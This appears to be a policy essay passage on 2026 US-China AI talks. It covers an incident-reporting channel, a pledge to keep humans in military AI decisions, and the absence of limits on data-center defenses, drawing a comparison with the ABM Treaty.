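Official talks on AI between the United States and China have barely begun. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed to a new round of safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system in September for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and that the talks left out export controls on chips. Those controls would be an obvious thing to trade for limits on American data centers.

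President Xi visited Washington later that month. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But that night the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

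After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). China's official account says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent also said in November that the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

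None of these announcements covers fortification, sabotage, off-switches or inspections of data centers. The first AI dialogue between China and the United States was part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials could discuss chip sales there, but talks on limiting interceptors would have to include the armed forces.

The incident channel could still help with some of the problems that defenses create. If a fire destroyed an American data center during a standoff over Taiwan, Washington could ask whether China was responsible before deciding how to respond. The governments could also use it to announce large underground projects before satellites found them. The ABM Treaty came nearly five years after McNamara first explained the case against missile defenses to Kosygin at Glassboro, and its negotiators only had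 to limit weapons that both countries could see.
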